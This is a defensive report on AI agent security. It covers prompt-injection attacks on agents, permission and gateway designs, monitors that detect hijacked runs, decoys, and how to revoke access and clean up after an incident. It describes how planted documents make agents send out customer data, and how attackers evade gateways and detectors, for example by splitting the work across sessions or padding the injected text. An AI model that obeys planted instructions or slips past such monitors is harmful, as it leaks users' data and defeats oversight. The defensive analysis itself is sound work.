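Most of the direct-harm attacks that succeeded did so because they needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks got through. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar entry. The other four deleted files, because the list did not forbid deleting a file after reading one.

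Muruaga also designed 23 attacks specifically against the gateway, and all of them turned out as predicted, including one that the gateway was expected to fail to stop. In that attack, an agent reads a confidential file in one session and sends it out in another. The gateway misses this because it starts a new history for each session.

That gap becomes more important when an attacker controls more than one party. The main threat model assumes a single compromised party, but Muruaga argues that both proofs still hold with two or more. Two compromised agents in the same session share one history, so one cannot read a file and have the other send it. If they are in separate sessions, though, one can leave the data where the other can find it. Closing this gap would require the gateway to keep records of the data's origin after a session ends.

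The Binance intruders controlled several engineers' computers over nine days, so they could have started as many sessions as they liked. They also used an engineer's token to deploy their own program. A gateway on the AI tool could have checked that step only if Binance had also routed such deployments through it.

### Keeping outside text away from the choice of action

Another approach is to stop outside text from influencing which actions the agent takes. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this by deriving the plan from the user's request alone and giving different jobs to different models.

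At the furniture company, an employee might ask for a summary of the day's enquiries. One model would see only that request and plan to open the enquiries, summarise them and show the employee the result. A second model would read the enquiries but could not call any tools. The planted request for customers' contact details might spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a database search or an email to the plan. CaMeL also attaches restrictions to data, so that a planned step cannot send it to the wrong place.

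This kind of design provides a guarantee that training a model cannot, but it makes the agent less flexible. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that such systems struggle to adapt while they run. The design suits tasks that a planner can lay out in advance. Cline's bot couldn't work that way because it had to read a stranger's bug report to find out what to investigate. If the report had been barred from influencing its next step, the bot could have done little.

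Even an agent that follows a fixed plan can act on false details. If the plan is to pay an invoice, the agent still has to take the account number from the invoice, and an attacker may have written that number. The system would need a separate rule, such as paying only accounts already on file.

Other recent designs let the model choose its actions and then check them against rules. One tracks how sensitive the data is and prevents it from flowing to outside destinations. In Muruaga's simplified simulation of that method, 1.7% of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks succeeded. Another, Progent, lets a company write rules for each tool. Its current version reports that 1.0% of attacks succeed on AgentDojo and 3.9% on Agent Security Bench when a model writes the rules, and none when people write them. Progent also automatically applies changes that tighten the rules but requires a person's approval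 for changes that loosen them. This protects against an attacker persuading the agent to expand its own permissions.

### How 21 systems let users decide

What an agent may properly do often depends on the user, even if a company sets one policy for everybody. One traveller may want an agent to send their passport details to a small booking service, while another may never want it to share them. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users influence an agent's permissions.

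Six of them accept rules in ordinary language. Another five predict the rules from the user's request or other context, and one predicts them from a few of the user's past decisions. The rest require more effort from the user. Some offer fixed choices like those on a phone ("always", "once" or "never"), some have the user label data as private or public, and some accept structured rules. One lets users write a policy as program code.

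The systems differ just as much in how they enforce their rules. Twelve use ordinary code or ask the user to decide, so an attacker cannot use planted instructions to make the enforcement mechanism allow an exception. Several others use a language model to judge whether an action is allowed or to write the code that checks this. Planted instructions can manipulate that model too, especially if it receives the same text as the agent.

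Eleven of the 21 systems define their policies formally, which makes it easier to establish exactly what the policies permit. But none of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement code does what the policy requires, and none combines formal policies and predictable enforcement with little effort for the user.

Six of the 21 systems state no threat model, a serious omission because readers cannot tell whether the system is supposed to resist a malicious tool, a planted email or merely a model that makes mistakes. The systems that do state one mostly address an agent that has been misled. Michael and Roesner found only one system that addresses malicious users in a multi-user setting, the problem Binance may have faced if the intruders gave its tool orders from an engineer's account.

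Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. That matters because people give permissions for one task and forget about them, as Zscaler's unused Drift connection showed.

### Approving by habit

Commercial agents mostly handle difficult decisions by asking the user. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026, and four relied on approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that its permission settings covered. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. The researchers could not set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail in it without the approval it needed elsewhere.

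Some of the settings were misleading. With Claude set to "Needs approval", a user would reasonably have expected a prompt, but the agent created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred permission from the user's request. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date.

A prompt protects the user only if they read it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, compares agents that ask too often to an attack in which a thief sends repeated login requests until the victim approves one. Users of such agents may similarly learn to click "allow" just to keep working. Michael and Roesner cite studies of other software in which people who faced too many privacy decisions ignored warnings or gave away more access than they meant to. This makes it very plausible that users will approve agents' requests out of habit. But NIST describes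 the problem without measuring it, and the studies did not involve agents, so neither shows how often people approve a harmful action.

Careful users can make the wrong decision too. A prompt asking whether to email a file to a supplier may look reasonable if it doesn't mention that the idea came from a stranger's document. NIST also warns that an agent that can ask users questions can ask for their passwords, which could let it impersonate them.

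One remedy is to ask for approval only for actions that matter. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Its examples are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. Muruaga's gateway scores each action by how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent needs an approval that works once and only for that exact action, so an attacker cannot use the approval for one payment to make another.

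NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a series of actions in advance. These would reduce how often the user is prompted, provided that something other than the model enforces the plan. Muruaga points out that "always ask before deleting" is only an instruction, which the model may ignore.

### Are narrow permissions worth the cost?

One objection to narrow permissions is that they make an agent less useful, which defeats the purpose of having one. Muruaga's results give this some support. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 84% of users' tasks without the gateway. With all the rules in force, it completed about 70% when nobody was available to give approvals and about 76% when a simulated person was. Even with approvals, then, it lost roughly one in ten of the tasks it could otherwise do.

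| Type of task | No gateway | Gateway, no approvals | Gateway, simulated approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The simulated person approved every action that nothing else blocked, as someone approving by habit would. A person who read each request carefully might refuse some or take a while to answer, so requiring approval could hinder the agent more in practice.

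Limiting permissions affects some agents more than others, however. The travel agent's performance did not drop once it could get approvals, while the banking agent's fell by ten percentage points. A company can therefore start with narrow permissions and widen them for the tasks that fail, which is a nuisance but easier than dealing with a theft that wider permissions allowed. This approach is close to the gradual deployment that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends.

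Narrow permissions don't prevent misuse of the actions an agent has to be able to take, and 60.4% of the direct-harm attacks on InjecAgent succeeded for that reason. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, must be able to send money. Making the permission more specific, such as by limiting the size of payments, can reduce this misuse. The rest has to be detected, but there is less of it to watch for.

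Narrow permissions also help against attackers who never deal with the model, as Sophos's limited use of Drift showed.

Least privilege is harder to apply to access that is not listed anywhere, such as the ability of Cline's bot to write to a shared build cache. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find forgotten credentials or exploit a flaw to gain more access. An administrator therefore has to examine the machine the agent runs on as well as the agent's permission settings.

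### A survey that cannot settle the question

According to a contributed article in The Hacker News, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that enforced least privilege. This looks like strong evidence for least privilege, but the author works for XM Cyber, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, and took the figures from Infosecurity Magazine.

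The gap is large, but the organisations in the survey chose their own permissions, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how many agents they run. Suppose permissions had no effect, and 80% of organisations with many agents had an incident, compared with 10% of those with few. If 94% of the over-privileged group had many agents, its incident rate would be (0.94 × 80%) + (0.06 × 10%), or about 76%. If only 10% of the least-privilege group had many agents, its rate would be (0.10 × 80%) + (0.90 × 10%), or 17%. The survey found these same two rates, so the number of agents alone could explain the whole gap.

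Such a lopsided split is unlikely, but smaller differences could add up. Organisations that enforce least privilege probably also patch their systems faster and train their staff better. A company may also discover that its AI had too much access only because it investigated an incident. Comparing similar teams before and after some of them tightened their permissions would be much better evidence.

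### What governments recommend

The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

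Much of its advice concerns identity. Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and the organisation should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to all others. Credentials should expire when the job is finished, and agents should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them. A central service should check authorisation at every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any authority they delegate should have an expiry time and be recorded.

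One of its invented examples shows why these measures belong together. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's actions. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments under the agent's name. The company is slow to notice because the logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent.

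The guidance also suggests requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate risk, and adding a person for the most serious ones. Approval by several agents offers less protection than it appears to if they all run on the same model and read the same text, because an instruction that fools one may well fool the others.

Its advice to avoid sensitive tasks would rule out many current uses, including assistants that search a company's mail and files. A company that goes ahead anyway can still follow the rest of the advice, but it should recognise that it has accepted a risk that six government agencies advised against.

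NIST has published less specific advice on agents so far. Its February paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to an August blog post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The post draws on public comments on that paper and criticises several common shortcuts: sharing a person's password with an agent, giving it keys that last for months or years, and running it under an employee's own account. It recommends existing standards that can limit a token to particular operations, and points to newer ones, still in development, that would narrow authority as one agent delegates to another. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

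NIST's guidance on tokens in general is further along, with final guidelines for protecting access tokens from theft and misuse announced on 15 September (NIST, 2026). According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those that programs use to connect to one another. Drift's customers depended on tokens of that kind. Stealing them in the same way should be harder if a supplier follows the guidelines, whether or not its product contains a language model.

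## Detecting misuse when every action is authorised

An attacker who hijacks an agent with narrow permissions may still do harm using only permitted actions, so a defender needs signs of misuse other than attempts to exceed those permissions.

### Why the usual alarms stay quiet

Most security alarms are designed to detect break-ins. The article in The Hacker News that called the kill chain obsolete lists the usual ones: security software that catches malware on a computer, network monitoring that detects an intruder moving between machines, and identity systems that flag an account that gains new privileges. EchoLeak showed that a planted instruction may set off none of these alarms, because it needs no malware, new login or extra permissions.

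Agents set off many security alerts while doing legitimate work. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analyses 16.9 million alerts from companies' security teams. About 73,000 came from the use of AI tools and agents, and the monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Coding agents caused most of these AI-related alerts, because they open command shells, read stored credentials and download packages, much as an intruder would.

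Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% pointed to a real risk, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards off. Only 0.02%, about 15 alerts, came from real attacks. The count leaves out any attack that set off no alarm, so it doesn't show that attacks through agents are rare. It suggests that an analyst who sees one of those 15 alerts has good reason to expect another false alarm.

### Signals that remain

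In the ATLAS example, a stranger's document caused the furniture company's sales assistant to email out customers' details, using only actions the assistant was allowed to take. Four signals could still reveal the theft if the company's logs preserve them.

| Signal | At the furniture company | What the log must hold |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent read before it acted | A stranger's document asked for customers' contact details | Each input and where it came from |
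| The order of its actions | It opened an enquiry, searched for customers, then sent an email | Every tool call, its time and the task it belonged to |
| Where the data went | To an address that first appeared in the document | The details of each call, such as the recipient, and the result |
| A mismatch with the request | The employee asked only for a summary | Who made the request and its exact wording |

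The log also needs to identify the agent separately from the employee.

Each signal is weak alone. Many legitimate tasks involve reading a stranger's message and then sending an email. A detector therefore needs to analyse the whole task. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends judging an agent's full run instead of each action.

### What logs record now

Cloud services already record many of an agent's actions. Salesforce's event logs preserved the Drift attackers' queries, and Amazon's CloudTrail records requests to open files in Amazon's cloud storage. Such logs can show that an agent's account opened a file, but not what the user had asked for or which email the agent had just read. The company using the agent has to record those in the software that runs it.

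*AgentWall* (2026), a design for a safety layer between an agent and the user's computer, records each action the agent proposes, the decision on it, any approval and the outcome. Researchers have also built detectors on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, but these can still be inaccurate. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one that was trained on 35,000 synthetic OpenTelemetry records and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

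Comparing the agent's own log with Salesforce's would help detect the use of stolen tokens. If a query appears in Salesforce's log but the agent's log has no matching tool call, someone else is probably using the agent's credential. In the Drift case, however, Salesloft held one log and its customers held the other, so neither could easily have compared them.

Attackers can also write parts of a log, such as the name of a file they request. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates suspicious activity in cloud storage, warns that attackers can use this text to plant instructions for the investigating model. A company that uses a language model to review its logs needs to protect that model from prompt injection too.

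### AgentGuardian: learning rules from past behaviour

One way to recognise misuse is to compare an agent's behaviour with its own past. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, January 2026) records an agent's tool calls during a trial period in which people give the agent only legitimate tasks, then turns those records into rules.

AgentGuardian uses these records to map which tool may follow which. If the agent always listed a folder's contents before opening a file, opening a file before listing the folder breaks the rules. The system also limits the inputs each tool may receive. It converts each call into 150 numbers that represent its text, timing and size, and groups similar calls. A language model then writes a text pattern covering the inputs in each group, and AgentGuardian adds limits on attributes such as time of day and input length. If the agent later attempts a call outside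 the rules, the system raises an alert and can stop the agent.

Grouping is supposed to let the agent handle new inputs. A travel agent that has seen requests about New York and Chicago should also accept one about Boston. But the patterns can easily be too loose. Abaev and colleagues describe one rule as limiting a research agent to text files in two folders. The printed pattern has a third option that matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also open text files in other folders.

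AgentGuardian was tested on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support system. For each one, it learned rules from 60 legitimate runs, and the rules were then tested on 40 more legitimate runs and 10 violations.

| Result | Research assistant | IT support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Legitimate runs wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
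| Legitimate runs flagged because the model made a mistake | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

Abaev and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 10%, which excludes the six runs in the last row. In those runs the agent's model invented file names or chose irrelevant tools, and AgentGuardian correctly flagged the errors. But no attacker was involved, so a security analyst looking for attackers would count these as false alarms too, which raises the rate to 17.5% (14 of the 80 legitimate runs).

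The 90% detection rate is uncertain because there were only 20 violations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The violations were also fairly crude. The published examples include misspelt email addresses, a forbidden folder, and IT requests with a command added, such as one to list every user on the network. None of these examples is an instruction planted in a document, although the paper treats these as a main threat. The legitimate examples include a Gmail address, so the learned rules might well accept an attacker's correctly spelt Gmail address.

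AgentGuardian can wrongly reject legitimate tasks that differ from those in the trial. Of the eight runs it wrongly rejected, four had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four followed a sequence of steps that the trial had not included. A company can update the rules, but someone then has to decide whether each new behaviour is legitimate. A longer trial helps somewhat. With 10 examples, the pattern for writing files accepted any text, while 60 examples produced a much more restrictive one. The trial must also be free of attacks, because AgentGuardian would otherwise learn to treat an attacker's behaviour as normal.

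### Tracing where each detail came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) focuses on where each detail in a tool call came from. It has the agent record whether a detail, such as a recipient's address, came from the user's request, a trusted source or text that an outsider could have written. The agent might report this wrongly, so the system also searches the untrusted text for the same value.

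Agent-Sentry checks each action in up to three ways. A classifier trained on earlier runs, both legitimate and hijacked, assesses the order of the actions and where their details came from. If the result is inconclusive, the system checks whether recipients, account numbers and similar values come from trusted sources and have appeared in earlier legitimate runs. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

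On 5,380 recorded runs from seven simulated agents, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the legitimate runs. It used the language model to judge only 3.1% of actions, which keeps the system fairly fast. Sequeira and Iqbal reused attacks from two existing test collections and paired them with many new user requests, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

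Agent-Sentry raised more false alarms for the shopping and GitHub agents, blocking about 6% to 8% of their legitimate runs. Their ordinary work depends on details from strangers, such as product listings and bug reports, as did the work of Cline's bot. Agent-Sentry also cannot reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number.

### Reading the whole run

Other detectors assess the complete record of a task after it finishes. This can be too late to prevent the damage, but the assessment covers everything the agent did. DriftNet, a small model built for this purpose, also labels each step, so an investigator can see where the planted instruction came in and which actions followed from it.

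Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) tested DriftNet on 1,722 synthetic runs by agents that handled tasks such as email, banking and coding. It caught 763 of 775 hijacked runs (98.5%) and wrongly flagged 8 of 525 ordinary ones (1.5%). It also flagged 6 of 204 legitimate runs designed to look suspicious, but none of the 218 runs in which the agent read a planted instruction and resisted it.

A much simpler detector, which counted features such as outside recipients and suspicious words, caught 58% of the hijacked runs. It caught just 17% of the attacks in which the agent continued the user's task for several steps before obeying the attacker, while DriftNet caught 93%. This is good evidence that the order of actions contains useful information.

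DriftNet may not work on a real company's agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, rebuilt its design, trained it on the same synthetic collection and tested it on runs from AgentDojo. They measured how often a detector scores a randomly chosen hijacked run above a randomly chosen legitimate one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The rebuilt detector scored 0.998 on the synthetic runs and 0.481 on AgentDojo. When they trained it on AgentDojo instead, it scored 0.956 there.

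Part of the cause may be how researchers made the test data. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary synthetic runs used for training but in under 5% of the hijacked ones, so a detector could do well by checking the date. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attacks appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no legitimate ones, but a real attacker would have no reason to use them.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that simpler detectors depended on cues that change easily. When they hid every tool's name, as if a company had replaced all its tools since training, one detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. When they added 1,200 characters to the planted text, the share of attacks it caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether agents would still obey the longer text.

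One monitor, AlignmentCheck, did work on both collections. Meta released it in 2025. The monitor prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. The prompt includes the user's request and the agent's actions, but none of the text the agent read. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of legitimate ones with Llama 3.3, and 88% and 4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These results may be too favourable, because Meta had already evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo. On the synthetic runs, the Claude version wrongly flagged 31%.

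AlignmentCheck's results suggest that a mismatch between the agent's actions and the user's request is a more reliable sign of misuse than the style of the text. It is therefore important to log the request, which many cloud activity records omit.

### Ten malicious calls in a million

A low false alarm rate can still produce far too many alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It catches about ten malicious calls and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 1% of its alarms are real. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours, or a full day's work for about ten people.

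Grouping the calls by task can help, depending on how the company does it. Suppose each task takes 20 calls, so there are 50,000 tasks a day, and the ten malicious calls come from two hijacked tasks, five from each.

| When the company raises an alarm | False alarms a day | Hijacked tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| For every flagged call | 1,000 | 2 |
| Once for each task with at least one flagged call | 990 | 2 |
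| Once for each task with at least two flagged calls | 9 | 2 |
| When a detector of whole tasks, with the same error rates, flags one | 50 | 2 |

Combining the alarms from the same task barely helps, because independent false alarms rarely fall in the same task. Requiring two flagged calls in a task removes 99% of the false alarms, but the company would then usually miss a hijacked task with only one malicious call, such as a single payment. False alarms in real systems tend to cluster, because an unusual but legitimate task may set off several. If they do, the second row of the table would improve and the third would get much worse.

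Judging each task as a whole reduces false alarms to 50 a day if the error rate is 0.1% per task, because the detector makes 50,000 decisions a day instead of a million. None of the detectors described so far came close to that error rate in its main test. At 50,000 legitimate tasks a day, DriftNet's rate for ordinary runs would produce about 760 false alarms, Agent-Sentry's about 1,800 and AgentGuardian's official rate about 5,000.

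Published tests tend to hide this problem. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test data. They calculated that if only 2% of tasks were hijacked, a detector that scored 0.879 on their ranking measure would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one. If 0.1% were hijacked, one alarm in 250 would be real, and the rate in the example above is lower still, at 0.004%.

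The share of alarms that are real also depends on the mix of legitimate tasks. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of that detector's alarms would be real if all the legitimate tasks were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they all looked suspicious. A company whose agents do a lot of unusual work should therefore expect more false alarms than a published test suggests.

A company can reduce the workload by sending only some tasks to the detector, such as those in which the agent read outside text and then sent data to a new address. If 1% of tasks fit that description, a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of them would raise about eight false alarms a day instead of 750. However, the detector would never see hijacked tasks that the filter excludes, such as those in which the attacker has data sent to a familiar address.

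### Decoys

A decoy is a fake credential, file or tool that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In principle it avoids the base-rate problem, because even a million legitimate calls should never touch it.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on AI agents that were trying to steal records from a small mock service. The service had a real flaw, a debugging page that revealed a working key. In two runs with decoys placed elsewhere, the agent took the real key and exported the records in six requests. It ignored the decoys because it had no reason to explore once it had found a way in.

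Ghifiardi then removed the real key and put a fake one in its place. In 60 sessions with a smaller model, the results were as follows:

| Defence | Records stolen | Attacker detected and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Debugging page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key on the debugging page | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the flaw was enough to prevent the theft, and the fake key also revealed the attacker. The agents' instructions told them about the debugging page, so the test doesn't measure how often they would find the decoy on their own.

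A legitimate agent may also use a decoy. In a separate test, Ghifiardi gave one the correct key, but it visited the debugging page, chose the fake key and lost its access. Another legitimate agent saw the fake key and ignored it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends adding decoy tools with names like "admin_shell" to an agent's list of tools, but its claim that any call to one is certain proof of an attack is too strong. Abaev and colleagues saw an IT support agent choose irrelevant tools with no attacker involved, and such an agent might try a decoy that seems to offer administrator access.

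The chance of catching a thief also depends on the number of decoys. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, consider an attacker who gets an agent to reveal one credential, chosen at random from m real ones and k decoys. If the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability β, the chance of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real credentials, eight decoys and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detecting an attacker who picks one credential at random is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. The chance falls towards zero if the attacker can recognise the real ones, for example because a tool's settings show which key it uses. It rises if the attacker takes everything, as the Drift attackers did when they exported whole support cases. A fake key in one of those cases could have raised an alarm when they tried to use it, but they would already have had the data.

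For an agent that handles customer records, a decoy might be the record of an invented customer. The agent may legitimately read that record during an ordinary search, so the company would have to watch for the invented details leaving its systems.

### How normal does a hijacked agent look?

The Hacker News article argued that when an attacker uses an agent's existing workflow, "everything looks normal". This is often true of a single action. If an assistant sends hundreds of emails a day, one email gives an analyst little evidence of misuse, and the security tools most companies already have may record nothing more than that email.

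Misuse can be detected over a complete task even when every action is authorised. When a planted instruction makes an agent do something its user did not ask for, its actions no longer match the request. AlignmentCheck found about nine in ten hijacked AgentDojo runs from the request and the actions alone. The harder problem is that many legitimate runs also look abnormal, because an agent may take a strange route to a proper goal, invent a file name or use a key it was not supposed to use.

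These detection rates would probably fall against an attacker who knew about the detector. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included attackers who adapted to the detector.

In some attacks the agent's behaviour may look normal. When an agent pays an invoice with a false account number, for example, the only clue may be that the account is new for that supplier.

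An attacker who has taken over an employee's account can hide just as well, because the attacker writes the request. The tests of Agent-Sentry and DriftNet assume an honest user, so their results don't apply here. AgentGuardian caught eight of ten suspicious requests to the IT support system, but the requests contained obvious commands. Any of these systems would have very little to detect if an intruder asked a sales assistant for one customer's details at a time, as the employee does every day.

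## Cutting off and cleaning up after a hijacked agent

Suppose the furniture company discovers that its sales assistant has been emailing customers' details to a stranger. The company doesn't yet know whether a planted document misled the assistant, somebody stole its access token or an intruder took over an employee's account. It can still start to respond, roughly in this order:

1. Stop the agent, along with its scheduled jobs and any other agents it has started.
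2. Cut off its credentials at every service it connects to.
3. Find out what it read, changed and sent.
4. Remove anything the attacker left behind.
5. Undo the damage where possible, and replace any passwords or keys the attacker may have seen.
6. Restore service gradually, with new credentials.

If a planted document is directing the assistant, stopping the assistant ends the attack, unless it has already sent its token to the attacker. If somebody has stolen the token, stopping the assistant only halts legitimate work, because the customer database will accept the token whether or not the assistant is running. The company should therefore stop the assistant and revoke its token at the same time.

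*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends copying the evidence before containing the attack. But an attacker could finish stealing the database while staff make copies. Revoking a token leaves the agent's memory intact, so the company can revoke first and copy the memory before cleaning it. The framework also lists resetting an AI system's memory as a containment step, which would destroy evidence if staff did it before copying the memory.

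### Why a revoked token may still work

The standard way to cancel an agent's access and refresh tokens is to send a request to the authorisation server that issued them. The standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommends the same for access tokens.

Some access tokens are hard to revoke because they are self-contained, carrying their own permissions and expiry time, protected by a digital signature. The service holding the data checks the signature without contacting the authorisation server, so it can keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Other access tokens are only references that the service has to look up with the authorisation server each time, so revoking one can take effect at the next request.

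Suppose the assistant has a self-contained token that lasts one hour, and a thief has copied both of its tokens.

| Time | Event | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The server issues the access token | Read the database |
| 10:10 | The company stops the assistant | Read the database |
| 10:15 | The company revokes the refresh token | Read the database, but not get another access token |
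| 11:00 | The access token expires | Nothing |

The thief can keep using the token for 45 minutes after the revocation, and would have had almost an hour if the server had issued it just before 10:15. The Drift attackers needed less than three and a half minutes to export Cloudflare's support cases. A company that cannot wait for the token to expire should also block the assistant's account in the database itself.

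*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, puts the gap at up to 90 minutes in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

Changing the user's password may not help either. Many agents run on a server and hold their own refresh tokens. According to Microsoft, such a token keeps working after the user changes or resets their password. It also works after an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, but not if they do so in the Entra admin centre. The token lasts 90 days by default, and each use produces a new one without cancelling the old one, so a thief could keep renewing a stolen copy. An administrator should therefore revoke the tokens explicitly.

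The company may have to do this in several places. A forum reply to adam.bate's question about Auth0, another sign-in service, said that Auth0 doesn't learn of password changes at Microsoft (*Is it possible to revoke refresh token when user changes password*). *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would revoke all of a user's tokens at one authorisation server, but a success reply would mean only that revocation had begun, and cancelling access tokens would be optional.

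### Continuous access evaluation

Continuous access evaluation lets services reject an Entra ID access token before it expires. If an administrator disables an account or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra ID notifies the services that hold the data, and they reject the user's existing access tokens. Microsoft warns that this can take up to 15 minutes. Services can also immediately reject a request from outside an approved range of IP addresses.

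ERNW timed how long four Microsoft services took to reject a token, measuring each combination of service and event three times. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected it within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, which handles email, often took up to five minutes. Address restrictions took effect instantly in every measurement. Three measurements are too few for precise estimates, but they show the method can be much faster than waiting for a token to expire.

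Its main weakness is that few services support it. ERNW could inspect tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found support in only 33 of them (4.5%). It found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. Companies other than Microsoft have no public interface for adding it to their own services.

A thief with a stolen refresh token may also be able to avoid the system by requesting an access token that it doesn't cover, because the program making the request chooses which kind to ask for. Covered tokens can last up to 28 hours, so if nothing triggers a revocation, a thief could use one for much longer than an ordinary token. ERNW found that administrators can prevent these long lifetimes by setting how often users must sign in.

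Reducing the agent's permissions is no substitute for revoking its tokens. Microsoft does not list removing an account from a group among the events that trigger a notification, and it says group changes can take up to a day to apply.

Microsoft also has controls specifically for agents. An administrator can disable one agent's identity or, according to Microsoft, temporarily block sign-ins by every agent in the organisation. ERNW reports that Entra ID usually checks such policies only when it issues a token, so existing tokens may keep working. Disabling one agent would do little if the attacker controlled its blueprint, the template from which a company creates agent identities. Datadog Security Labs explains how to disable both a compromised agent's identity and its blueprint.

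### Separating the attacker's actions from the user's

Investigators next have to work out who caused each action. Giving the agent its own identity helps, and Microsoft lets administrators filter sign-in records to show only agents. But every action the agent takes is recorded under that identity, whether an employee or a planted document prompted it. If the agent uses the employee's identity instead, the records also mix its actions with the employee's own.

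To separate them, investigators can compare the database's records with the agent's log and the employee's requests.

| Action in the database's records | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No matching tool call in the agent's log | Somebody else used the token, or the employee acted directly |
| Matching tool call, and the employee asked for it | The employee, or an intruder using their account |
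| Matching tool call that nobody asked for, but a document the agent had read did | A planted instruction |
| Matching tool call with no apparent source | The model's mistake, a poisoned memory or an altered tool |

An unfamiliar internet address would point to a thief in the first case and an account takeover in the second. The address may look normal if the intruder worked from the employee's own computer, as the Binance attackers did when they used Engineer B's. Investigators would then have to ask the employee which requests they had made themselves.

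Investigators need the assistant's original output because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, a model generally won't produce exactly the same output from the same input. Running the task again may show that a document can mislead the assistant, but not that it did so on the day of the theft.

The agent may also have deleted the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an insider who asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any deletion.

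### Planted text that survives a restart

Restarting an agent may clear its current conversation, but the agent will usually reload its saved memories and search the same documents. If the furniture company leaves the planted document among the enquiries, the assistant may obey it again the next time somebody asks for a summary.

Deleting the document may not remove the planted passage from the search index. Many search systems store passages there as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, often alongside a copy of the text. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings.

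For poisoned memory, its sample procedure begins by suspending access to the affected memories and isolating the session. Analysts receive a snapshot of the memory and the queries they suspect came from the attacker, and compare the suspicious entries with earlier, harmless ones. They then delete or relabel the bad entries, and reset the agent if the attack affected how it plans.

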